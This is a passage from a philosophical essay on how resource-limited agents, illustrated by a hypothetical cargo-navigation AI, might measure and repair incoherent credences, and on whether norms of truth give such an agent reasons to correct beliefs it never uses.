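That means compliance takes much less computation, but it also means that an agent can stay coherent by not thinking. A machine that could find the fault in its desert credences in a millisecond, but never looks, still meets Hacking's standard, because the standard covers only what an agent does with the results of its reasoning and not how much reasoning it does.

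### Prices for every sentence

Logical induction describes how credences in mathematical claims could improve as an agent calculates. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's credences as prices in a market for tickets, each of which pays a dollar if a certain sentence is true. The market opens once a day, and a theorem prover running in the background publishes more results each day.

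The traders are computer programs that compute what to buy and sell from past prices. A trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's tickets before anyone knows which will pay by considering every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, and the market meets the criterion if no trader exploits it.

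In the sand example, if the market prices "odd" and "not odd" at 60 cents each, a trader can sell one ticket of each kind every day and make 20 cents a day at no risk. If the prices never changed, the trader's winnings would have no limit, so the criterion rules out keeping those prices forever. But if the market moves to 50 cents each after a thousand days, the winnings stop at $200, and the criterion is satisfied.

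Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds another trader to its list, gives each trader a limited budget, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders could make at most a tiny profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary smoothly with the prices. The algorithm proves that the criterion can be met, but it is far too slow for practical use.

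Each price is guaranteed to converge to a limit, and the limits obey the probability axioms. If a fast program can write out a list of theorems, the market's prices for them approach a dollar as the list goes on, even if the prover needs far longer to reach each proof. If the digits of pi look random to every fast trader, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents for ever more remote digits, beyond anything the traders can compute in time, which matches the credence that originally seemed right for the remote digit.

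All of these results concern the long run, so they guarantee nothing about the prices on the particular day an agent has to act. The prices may be incoherent that day, and no program can compute in general how long they will take to come within a cent of their limits.

The algorithm has nonzero prices for only finitely many sentences on any one day, but it eventually prices every sentence, including those that nobody will ever use. This does not by itself give an agent a reason to care about credences it never uses, because the traders' winnings are a device in a definition and no agent loses the $200. Andrews notes that the same principle, that coherence means the absence of profitable exploitation, underlies de Finetti's theorem. The same doubt applies to both when nobody is there to exploit the incoherence.

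A designer could admit only traders who deal in sentences that bear on the agent's choices. The market could then leave both sentences about the sand at 60 cents forever. Garrabrant and colleagues let in every fast trader because they wanted a general theory of reasoning about logic. That is a good reason for a theorist, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to deliver cargo. The best practical argument for the wider market is that a lemma with no bearing on the agent's choices may help to price a theorem that matters to them. This is the argument from inference again, and it supports including only the sentences that do help.

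### Going part of the way

An agent that lacks the logical ability or computing power to be fully coherent might still have reason to become less incoherent. But if slight incoherence were as bad as severe incoherence, such an agent would have no reason to make partial improvements.

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona's paper *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* proves that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, even if the agent doesn't reach full coherence. One is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, using a measure of distance that suits the scoring rule. Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that the same moves can also reduce how much money a bookmaker could extract from the agent.

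In the sand example, the straight line runs from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5). The last column gives the largest sure loss when each bet's stake is at most a dollar.

| Credence in each of "odd" and "not odd" | Total squared error, odd or even | Largest sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5200 | 20 cents |
| 0.58 | 0.5128 | 16 cents |
| 0.55 | 0.5050 | 10 cents |
| 0.52 | 0.5008 | 4 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0 |

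Correcting an incoherence halfway removes half of the sure loss but three-quarters of the avoidable error. An agent that cares about accuracy and has many faults should therefore correct the worst part of each before fully correcting any of them.

De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's credences coherent. In the sand example, that change is 0.2, whether the agent lowers both credences by 0.1 or one of them by 0.2.

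### Konek's amendment

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek accepts Staffel's general strategy but thinks she measured the wrong practical benefit. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5.

Joshua must choose between a safe option, which pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky option is better whenever the chance of heads is below 1/3, and with the actual chance it is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8. If Joshua consults his credence in heads, he rightly takes the risk. As that credence rises towards 0.5, he becomes harder to exploit, but once it passes 1/3 he switches to the worse option. If he consulted his credence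 in tails instead, he would take the risky option only if that credence exceeded 2/3, and on this path it stops at 0.5.

He does better if he keeps 0.2 for heads and raises his credence in tails towards 0.8. Halfway along that path his credences are 0.2 and 0.5, compared with 0.35 and 0.35 halfway along the other. A bookmaker could extract the same amount from either pair, but the first has an expected squared error of 0.41 and the second 0.545.

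Konek therefore replaces the Dutch book loss with guidance value, measured by the average loss from bad decisions. An agent then has separate scores for accuracy and guidance, which may weight the range of credences differently. For credences in a proposition and its denial, Konek proves that some small move towards coherence is certain to improve both scores, provided the two are similar enough.

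For credences x and y that sum to more than 1, similar enough has an exact meaning. Let r(q) be the weight that the accuracy score gives to a cutoff of q, divided by the decision weight there. The condition is that

xy / ((1 − x)(1 − y)) is greater than both r(x)/r(y) and r(y)/r(x).

Konek's example of a failure uses credences of 0.9 and 0.2 and compares the logarithmic score with the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. The left-hand side is 2.25, less than the larger ratio of about 2.35, so no small change is guaranteed to improve both scores.

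This difficulty can't arise for the sand pair. Because the two credences are equal, both ratios are 1, while the left-hand side is 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. Slightly lowering both credences therefore improves both accuracy and guidance, whatever the two scores are, as long as each score treats "odd" and "not odd" alike. If the credences are idle, though, only accuracy improves.

Konek points out that Staffel doesn't offer general advice about how to improve coherence. She says that whether improving it in a particular area is worth the mental energy depends partly on what else the agent could do with that energy.

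### Whether luck decides who is more coherent

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects to ranking incoherent agents by their distance from coherence. He imagines two agents who each spread weight over the possible biases of a coin. A coherent agent's weights would add up to 1. Agent A's add up to infinity and agent B's to π, so B is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies the weight of every bias by the probability of the result given that bias.

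If the coin lands tails, A's total is still infinite and B's is about 1.57, so B is still more coherent. If it lands heads, B's total is again about 1.57 but A's is exactly 1, so A has become perfectly coherent. Both agents reasoned in the same way, and which one is rated more rational depends on the coin. Babic thinks a standard of rationality shouldn't depend on chance in this way.

Babic's example works only if the agents don't rescale their weights after the toss. Under the same rule, a coherent agent that began with equal weight on every bias would end with a total of 1/2, whichever way the coin fell. So the totals reflect how probable the result was, as well as how incoherent the agent had been. Babic recognizes that ordinary coherence would face a similar problem without rescaling. He replies that someone who asks only whether credences are coherent can tell every agent to rescale,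 but someone who ranks degrees of incoherence can't, because rescaling removes the differences they want to rank. He argues that if all weights with a finite total can be made coherent by a single division, how far they were from coherence hardly matters.

An agent gains little by gradually reducing an error that it could remove with a single division. Dividing each of the three desert credences by the same number would make them coherent, but the machine would first have to discover that their sum must not exceed 2.

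De Bona and Staffel take the opposite approach to Babic and ask how an incoherent agent should learn without becoming more incoherent. Their agents have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", and 0.9 in B, where 0.8 would have been coherent. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Both would then be coherent about A, but only Jane's plan respects the equal credences they started with. De Bona and Staffel recommend plans that add as little incoherence as possible. An agent can draw new conclusions by the same rule, without first repairing its old credences. It can therefore contain an incoherence that it lacks the logic or computing power to remove, and sometimes, as with Jane, learning the answer removes the incoherence without a separate repair.

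### When better methods are less coherent

The accuracy results compare finished sets of credences, but a limited agent has to choose a method of forming them. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that more accurate methods are often less coherent.

One of his examples is about judging which of two cities is larger. A simple method compares them on the most reliable clue, such as whether each has an airport, and moves to the next clue only if they tie. This is quick and often accurate, but a city that beats the other on the top clue wins however badly it does on the rest. A natural improvement is to keep comparing until one city is ahead by two clues. Here are three cities with scores on five clues, in order of reliability.

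| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The improved method ranks A as larger than B, B as larger than C, and C as larger than A, which is impossible. The simple method ranks C first, B second and A third, and never produces such a cycle.

Using several methods can also lead to incoherence. An agent with many methods can choose the best one for each problem, but two methods may give conflicting answers to what is really one question. Thorstad observes that researchers have documented many kinds of incoherence in people, fewer in other animals, and no credible ones in plants.

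He argues that an agent may be able to reach coherence only by changing its methods, and that the new methods may produce worse credences overall. He illustrates this conflict between accuracy and coherence but doesn't claim that it always arises or measure how common it is. He doesn't dispute the dominance theorems either.

If a machine uses the same methods for idle and useful credences, making the idle ones coherent can make the useful ones less accurate. A rule that forced its judgments about the size of cities into a consistent order, for example, might make it less accurate about the cities it has to supply. The machine can avoid this by leaving its methods alone and correcting the idle credences afterwards. It can change 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5, but only because the conflict is so easy to see.

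### Three policies

A machine could repair all its credences in advance, repair each one when a choice calls for it, or never repair any. Suppose it has a million pairs like the sand pair and uses each at most once. Repairing them all in one batch costs a hundredth of a cent per pair. Repairing a pair on demand costs a tenth of a cent, because the machine must interrupt its work to find the conflict. Using an unrepaired pair loses one cent, the sand pair's average loss on randomly priced one-dollar tickets.

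| Share of pairs ever used | Repair everything | Repair on use | Never repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| None | $100 | $0 | $0 |

At these prices, repairing everything is cheapest if the machine will use more than a tenth of its pairs, and repairing each pair when it is used is cheapest if it will use fewer. Never repairing is cheapest only if the loss from a typical use is smaller than the cost of repairing on demand, as it would be if the stakes were five cents instead of a dollar.

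If a machine never uses any of its incoherent pairs of credences, repairing them only on use requires no computation, and neither does never repairing them. Repairing on use is still the better policy for a machine that isn't certain which credences it will use, because it requires more computation only when the machine turns out to need a credence.

If the machine has one second to make a choice about the fifty deserts, it can't search a quadrillion combinations first. It would have to repair its credences beforehand, settle for a partial repair, or act on incoherent credences and accept the loss. Early repair can therefore be very valuable when conflicts among credences are hard to resolve and the credences might be needed at short notice, even if that need is unlikely.

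Repairing everything also takes little computation if the machine never stores conflicting numbers. Suppose it treats the fifty deserts as unrelated, so that learning about one doesn't change its credences about the others. It can then store fifty credences and calculate any others from them. All of them will be coherent, although a complicated one may take a long time to calculate. But if the deserts are related, perhaps because the same wind fills several of them, the machine's credences will be coherent but less accurate than they could have been. It can store some of those relations too, but this requires more numbers and makes the calculations slower.

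## Whether a norm of truth can move an agent that does not value truth

Suppose the navigation system, whose only goal is to deliver cargo on time, notices that its credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about the sand are incoherent. It is also correctly certain that it will never use them. The accuracy argument counts against these credences, but the system values accuracy only where it helps with deliveries. Philosophers disagree about whether the system has any reason to repair them, and those who think it does must still explain how that reason could lead the system to make the repair.

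### Reasons that depend on goals

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that an agent has reason to believe something only because believing it would serve the agent's goals. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, say the view is appealing because it explains reasons for belief by the relation between means and ends, which seems to fit easily into a scientific picture of the world, and because it promises one theory for belief and action. Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, argues that believing what the evidence supports is generally useful, and that it would be an embarrassing coincidence if we also had reasons to believe it that were unrelated to usefulness.

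An instrumentalist would conclude that the cargo system has no reason to make the repair, because the repair serves none of its goals. An AI that wanted accurate beliefs for their own sake would have a reason, even if it never acted on those beliefs, because the repair would bring about something it wanted.

A person who intends an end ought to intend the necessary means, but believing isn't intending, so it is unclear how this rule could require anyone to believe something. This objection applies less to a machine that can edit its stored credences than to a person, because the machine can treat each edit as an action and compare it with its other options.

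### Kelly's objection

In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that we have reasons to believe things we don't care about. He had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and what he believed about it would not affect any of his goals. Yet if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have as much reason to believe it as if he had gone looking for the answer. *Against Epistemic Teleology*, a course handout on Kelly's argument, includes a case in which he would prefer not to know how a film he hasn't seen ends. Evidence that it ends a certain way would still give him a reason to believe that it does.

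Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, asks what goal could give him a reason to believe, on good evidence, that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City. He isn't curious about unicycles, and none of his plans involve them. A general goal of believing truths would give him a reason, but it would also give him a reason to go and count unicycles, and he has at most a weak reason to do that.

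The Sahara credences are harder still for an instrumentalist, because an idle credence by definition guides no choice. Unlike in Kelly's examples, no one has come across any evidence. Any reason the cargo system has to change these credences must be that its information doesn't support so much confidence in both propositions, or simply that the two credences are incoherent.

### Looking for a goal that the repair would serve

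Most instrumentalists answer Kelly by finding a goal he overlooked. Mark Schroeder imagines Mary, who wants new shoes. If she is wrong about the number of Jupiter's moons, that error might lead to others, and eventually to one that keeps her from getting the shoes. Her desire for shoes therefore gives her some reason to be right about Jupiter.

Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, objects that reasons this easy to come by are everywhere. There is also some chance that ignoring the evidence about Jupiter would help Mary get her shoes, but nobody counts that as a reason to ignore it. Schroeder therefore has to explain why we notice one kind of reason and not the other, and Willoughby argues that any good explanation would answer Kelly without Schroeder's reply. That reply also can't help with the sand credences, because no chain of inference leads from them to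 a delivery.

Willoughby, an instrumentalist, has a different defence. In his example, Max wants to avoid learning how a television series ends but hears it from a reliable colleague. Max has ordinary reasons to believe the colleague, such as not wanting to cause offence or seem odd. To remove them all, we have to imagine a man who wants only to get through the day and watch his show, and a god who guarantees that his response to the evidence will affect neither. Willoughby doubts that our judgments about such strange cases are reliable enough to refute a theory about what reasons actually are.

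This defence is reasonable for people but works less well for machines, since an engineer could build a system with a single goal and a stored estimate that its planner can't read.

Hilary Kornblith starts from the fact that any agent has to compare options. Someone choosing between two toasters needs accurate beliefs to tell which would serve her better, whatever she wants from a toaster. This gives her a good reason to have reliable methods of forming beliefs, but not yet a reason to use them for a belief she will never act on. Adam Leite tries to supply one by arguing that accepting the general rule of following the evidence serves our goals overall, even if following it on a particular occasion doesn't. Worsnip replies that if only the agent's goals matter, it is unclear why she should follow the rule when doing so plainly won't help.

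The cargo system shows that Leite's idea is partly right. The system has an ordinary practical reason to keep its usual consistency checks for the sand if exempting the sand would take more computation than running them. But if the exemption takes no computation and saves some later, the usefulness of the checks elsewhere gives the system no reason to keep them for the sand.

Michelle Dyke argues that a community that wants its members to believe accurately will adopt standards for belief, and that the community's goal gives each member a reason to follow them. This could cover beliefs about the sand if the community applies its standards to every subject, perhaps because it can't predict which beliefs its members will need. But the machine would have to be a member of the community in the relevant sense, and being owned by one is probably not enough.

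Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal to the goals an agent *should* have. In Steglich-Petersen's example, a gardener may have a strong practical reason to find out whether a lawn chemical harms the environment. Evidence that it does then gives him a reason to believe so, even if he isn't curious. But if nobody has a practical reason to find out whether the number of grains is odd, then on this account nobody has a reason to correct a credence about it. Steglich-Petersen accepts that result, and doesn't think that ignoring evidence on a trivial subject is a serious failing.

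He also argues that evidence permits belief but doesn't require it, because nobody has to believe every trivial thing their evidence supports, such as "grass is green or the moon is made of paper". Worsnip accepts this for propositions a person has never considered, but not for questions they are already considering. The cargo system is already examining its sand credences, so it can't excuse them by saying the subject never came up. It could still delete them and stop considering the question.

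Müller and Díaz tested how people without specialist training judge such cases. In one, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a reliable friend tells her it is milk. In the first study, 109 of 189 participants rejected at least one part of the set-up, and 69 said the character would prefer a true belief to a false one after all. Among those who accepted that the character was indifferent and had reliable information, agreement that she ought to believe it averaged about 5.5 on a 1-to-7 scale.

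Agreement was stronger among participants who thought Nancy should prefer to follow the available information. When the researchers considered all the proposed explanations together, only this one predicted whether participants said she ought to believe it, and a second study with 301 participants found the same. The result gives some support to Cowie and Steglich-Petersen, although participants might think Nancy should have that preference because they think everyone ought to follow the evidence. All the characters were also people, and someone who can't imagine Nancy being indifferent to the truth may easily imagine a navigation system being indifferent to it.

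### Reasons that bind whatever the agent wants

Worsnip defends the opposite view, that reasons for belief don't depend on goals. He compares belief with fear. A tiger that is about to pounce merits fear, and its size and bared teeth are reasons to be afraid. They remain reasons even if tigers can smell fear and being afraid makes an attack more likely. In the same way, strong evidence makes a proposition worthy of belief, whether or not believing it benefits the believer.

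Worsnip's view doesn't imply that every true belief is valuable, which helps it avoid a dilemma posed by Stephen Grimm. Grimm imagines someone who idly counts the motes of dust on a desk and carelessly concludes that there are eighteen. If only truths about important subjects have value, it is hard to say what is wrong with this belief. If all truths have value, then so does the truth about the dust, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. Worsnip can say that the evidence doesn't support the belief, without claiming that the truth about the dust has value.

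On his view, the cargo system has a reason to change its credences about the sand even though it is indifferent to truth, because its evidence doesn't support 0.6 in each. An instrumentalist may call this mysterious and ask what the reason consists in if it serves no goal. Worsnip answers that instrumentalists also rely on an unexplained principle, that an agent has a strong reason to believe whatever would further its goals. The cargo system couldn't defend that principle by saying that it wants to deliver cargo, because this would already assume that wanting something gives it reasons.

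Even if a norm of truth binds the system, it may not always favour coherence. Phillips (2015), in *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, imagines a mad scientist who offers a drug that greatly improves deductive powers, but only to people whose brain scans show that they believe both that seven is prime and that it isn't. A person who held these contradictory beliefs and took the drug would gain a great many true beliefs. If coherence matters only as a means to truth, it is hard to see what would be wrong with accepting the offer, yet the person would still seem to be violating some requirement.

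Phillips tries to avoid the conflict by limiting which alternative states count when we assess how well someone has pursued the truth. Worsnip considers a similar trade-off and concludes that getting oneself to hold the irrational belief might make sense, but that the belief would still be irrational. A self-modifying AI might actually face such a trade-off if an inconsistent shortcut in one part of its reasoning freed computing power that made the rest more accurate.

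### The argument from ethics to belief

Moral error theorists hold that all moral judgments are mistaken. They argue that these judgments presuppose categorical reasons, which would bind people whatever their desires or their society's conventions, and that no such reasons exist. Terence Cuneo and others respond by comparing ethics with belief. If categorical reasons can't exist, there are none for belief, yet there seem to be some. A departure board listing a train at 0825 gives a passenger a reason to believe the train leaves then, whatever she would like to believe. Cuneo and the others conclude that the error theorist's argument against moral reasons must be wrong.

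Cuneo describes three unwelcome results of denying reasons for belief: there would be no reason to believe anything, including the denial itself; no belief would be justified or rational; and no argument would support its conclusion. If he is right, it is risky to argue that categorical reasons are too strange to exist and that the cargo system therefore has no reason to correct its credences. On the same grounds, the passenger would have no reason to believe the departure board except one that depended on her goals.

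Bart Streumer accepts this sort of result and defends an error theory about all normative judgments. He and Jonas Olson deny that the position defeats itself, since a theory can be true even if nobody has a categorical reason to believe it. People who want true beliefs could still have a reason to follow the evidence, but that reason would depend on what they want. Olson later returned to the supposed parallel between ethics and belief in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory: The Parity Premise Reconsidered*.

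Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) attacks the argument from ethics with a dilemma. A departure board can make it more probable that a train leaves at 0825, and an error theorist can accept this. If making a claim more probable isn't the same as giving someone a reason to believe it, Cuneo hasn't shown that anyone has a categorical reason. If it is the same, a reason for belief is just a fact about probability, and no stranger than other such facts. Nobody has a comparable account of categorical moral reasons, so the parallel with ethics fails.

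One objection is that facts about probability may themselves be facts about what it is reasonable to believe, in which case the reduction explains nothing. Cowie thinks a defender of the argument would have to show separately that they are. In *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2015) responds to Cowie's earlier article, *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014), by arguing that moral and epistemic reasons are fundamentally the same relation. If so, it would be hard to reduce one kind of reason and not the other.

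Cowie doubts that evidence always gives people a reason to believe, and trivial truths are his main example. He compares the standards of belief with those of an institution, such as a game or a legal system. In a country with unjust laws, a person may have a legal reason to do something terrible but no genuine reason to do it. Similarly, the cargo system's credences about the sand may break the rules of belief, but those rules give it a genuine reason only if it has some reason to take part in the practice of forming beliefs about the sand. Someone might object that the system can't help having beliefs. Cowie, citing David Enoch, answers that being unable to leave an institution doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow its rules. He admits that this won't persuade people who already think that evidence is a reason to believe.

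### Truth as the aim of belief

On another view, no believer can be wholly indifferent to truth, because aiming at truth is part of what makes a state a belief. David Velleman uses this aim to distinguish believing something from imagining it or assuming it for the sake of argument. The believer doesn't have to intend the aim consciously, since a mental system that adjusts its states to fit the facts can supply it. Nishi Shah observes that when someone deliberates about whether to believe that it is raining, she finds herself asking whether it is raining, and the benefits of believing it no longer seem relevant.

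If this is right, a machine with beliefs about the sand in some sense already aims at truth about it, even if its only goal is delivery. But Kelly argues that a belief's aim needn't be the believer's. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out his comparison with the heart. The aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that a person with a heart aims to have one that pumps blood. An AI might likewise contain a component that developers built to predict accurately, while the system as a whole pursues something else.

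An AI could also have states that resemble beliefs but don't aim at truth. Suppose the cargo system's planner takes a detour whenever its stored number for "the bridge is closed" is above 0.5. The detour adds one hour to the trip and driving to a closed bridge adds five, so the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of closure is above 0.2. The evidence supports a chance of 0.3. If developers adjust the number only to improve delivery times, they will raise it above 0.5, perhaps to 0.6. A stored number of 0.3 would match the evidence, but the planner would then skip the detour, and the truck would lose an hour and a half on average instead of one.

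A second routine might have its own number for "the bridge is open", tuned to a different cutoff. The two numbers could easily sum to more than 1 without delaying any deliveries.

Velleman would presumably deny that these numbers are beliefs, because nothing adjusts them to fit the facts. One could also say that 0.6 is this machine's notation for a credence of 0.3. Both descriptions are compatible with the claim that belief aims at truth, but neither gives the machine a reason to change the numbers. If its sand numbers are of the same kind, they aren't incoherent beliefs. The claim that belief aims at truth therefore can't guarantee that an AI's stored numbers will be coherent, and may only mean that we should call them something other than beliefs.

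### How a norm could affect a machine

A norm can apply to an agent without affecting it. For example, a speed limit applies to a driver who hasn't noticed the sign, but it doesn't slow her down.

Two cargo systems could both fall under a norm of truth when only one has a process that compares related credences and brings them closer to what the evidence supports. Only that system will correct its credences about the sand. If the second system had the same process, both would make the correction, even if the norm didn't exist. The process explains the coherence, and it has to take some definite form in the machine, such as a goal of accuracy or a disposition to respond to evidence. A training objective can produce either.

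People can form beliefs from evidence without relying on a goal. Worsnip observes that people who see strong evidence about the unicycles come to believe what it indicates without first consulting a desire to know about unicycles. He thinks this supports the view that evidence gives reasons directly, since reasons ought to be capable of moving people. His observation also shows that an agent can follow the evidence on a subject it doesn't care about. But people respond this way because of how their minds work, and an engineer could build a machine that doesn't.

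Anyone who understands the correcting process, including an error theorist, can predict the machine's credences without mentioning what it ought to believe. But we could still use a norm of truth to explain what the process is for and which of its results are failures. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits explain why it displays 56 for 7 × 8, but we need arithmetic to explain why 54 would be a fault.

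The norm might also help explain why the machine has the process. Developers who think that beliefs ought to be accurate may train a system to be accurate on every subject, including useless ones. Their acceptance of the norm would then affect the machine, and the effect would be the same even if they were mistaken.

In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue, much as Gibbard did, that a concern for truth doesn't by itself single out the strictly proper scoring rules. Developers who accepted that accuracy matters and wanted coherence on every subject would still need a further reason to train with one.

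### What a self-revising AI would have to accept

Once an AI can rewrite its own reasoning, it matters whether it cares about accuracy or merely has accurate habits. The cargo system judges any proposed change by its effect on deliveries. If reconciling its credences about the sand uses computing time, it has a reason to exempt them, provided the exemption would help deliveries overall. As it formed new idle credences, it could then lose the coherence that training gave it. A system that also valued accuracy about every subject would make the exemption only if the benefit to deliveries outweighed the loss of accuracy.

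To be persuaded by argument alone to correct its credences, the cargo system would have to accept that the two stored numbers are credences and that a credence can be defective even if nobody will ever use it. It would also have to accept a measure of accuracy on which 0.6 and 0.6 is the worse pair, and agree that the defect gives it a reason to make the correction.

A machine could accept that it has a reason to correct its incoherent credences and still do nothing. If its planner ranks options only by delivery time, accepting that reason won't change the ranking, and neither will accepting that it ought to act on such reasons. The machine would need a planner that gives these reasons some weight, or a separate process that changes credences when it recognizes a fault in them.

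An instrumentalist might say that a machine with such a planner has acquired a new goal, while Worsnip could say that it has begun to respond to a reason it already had. They could agree about which changes to its program would make it replace credences of 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5, and still disagree about whether it had been making a mistake before.
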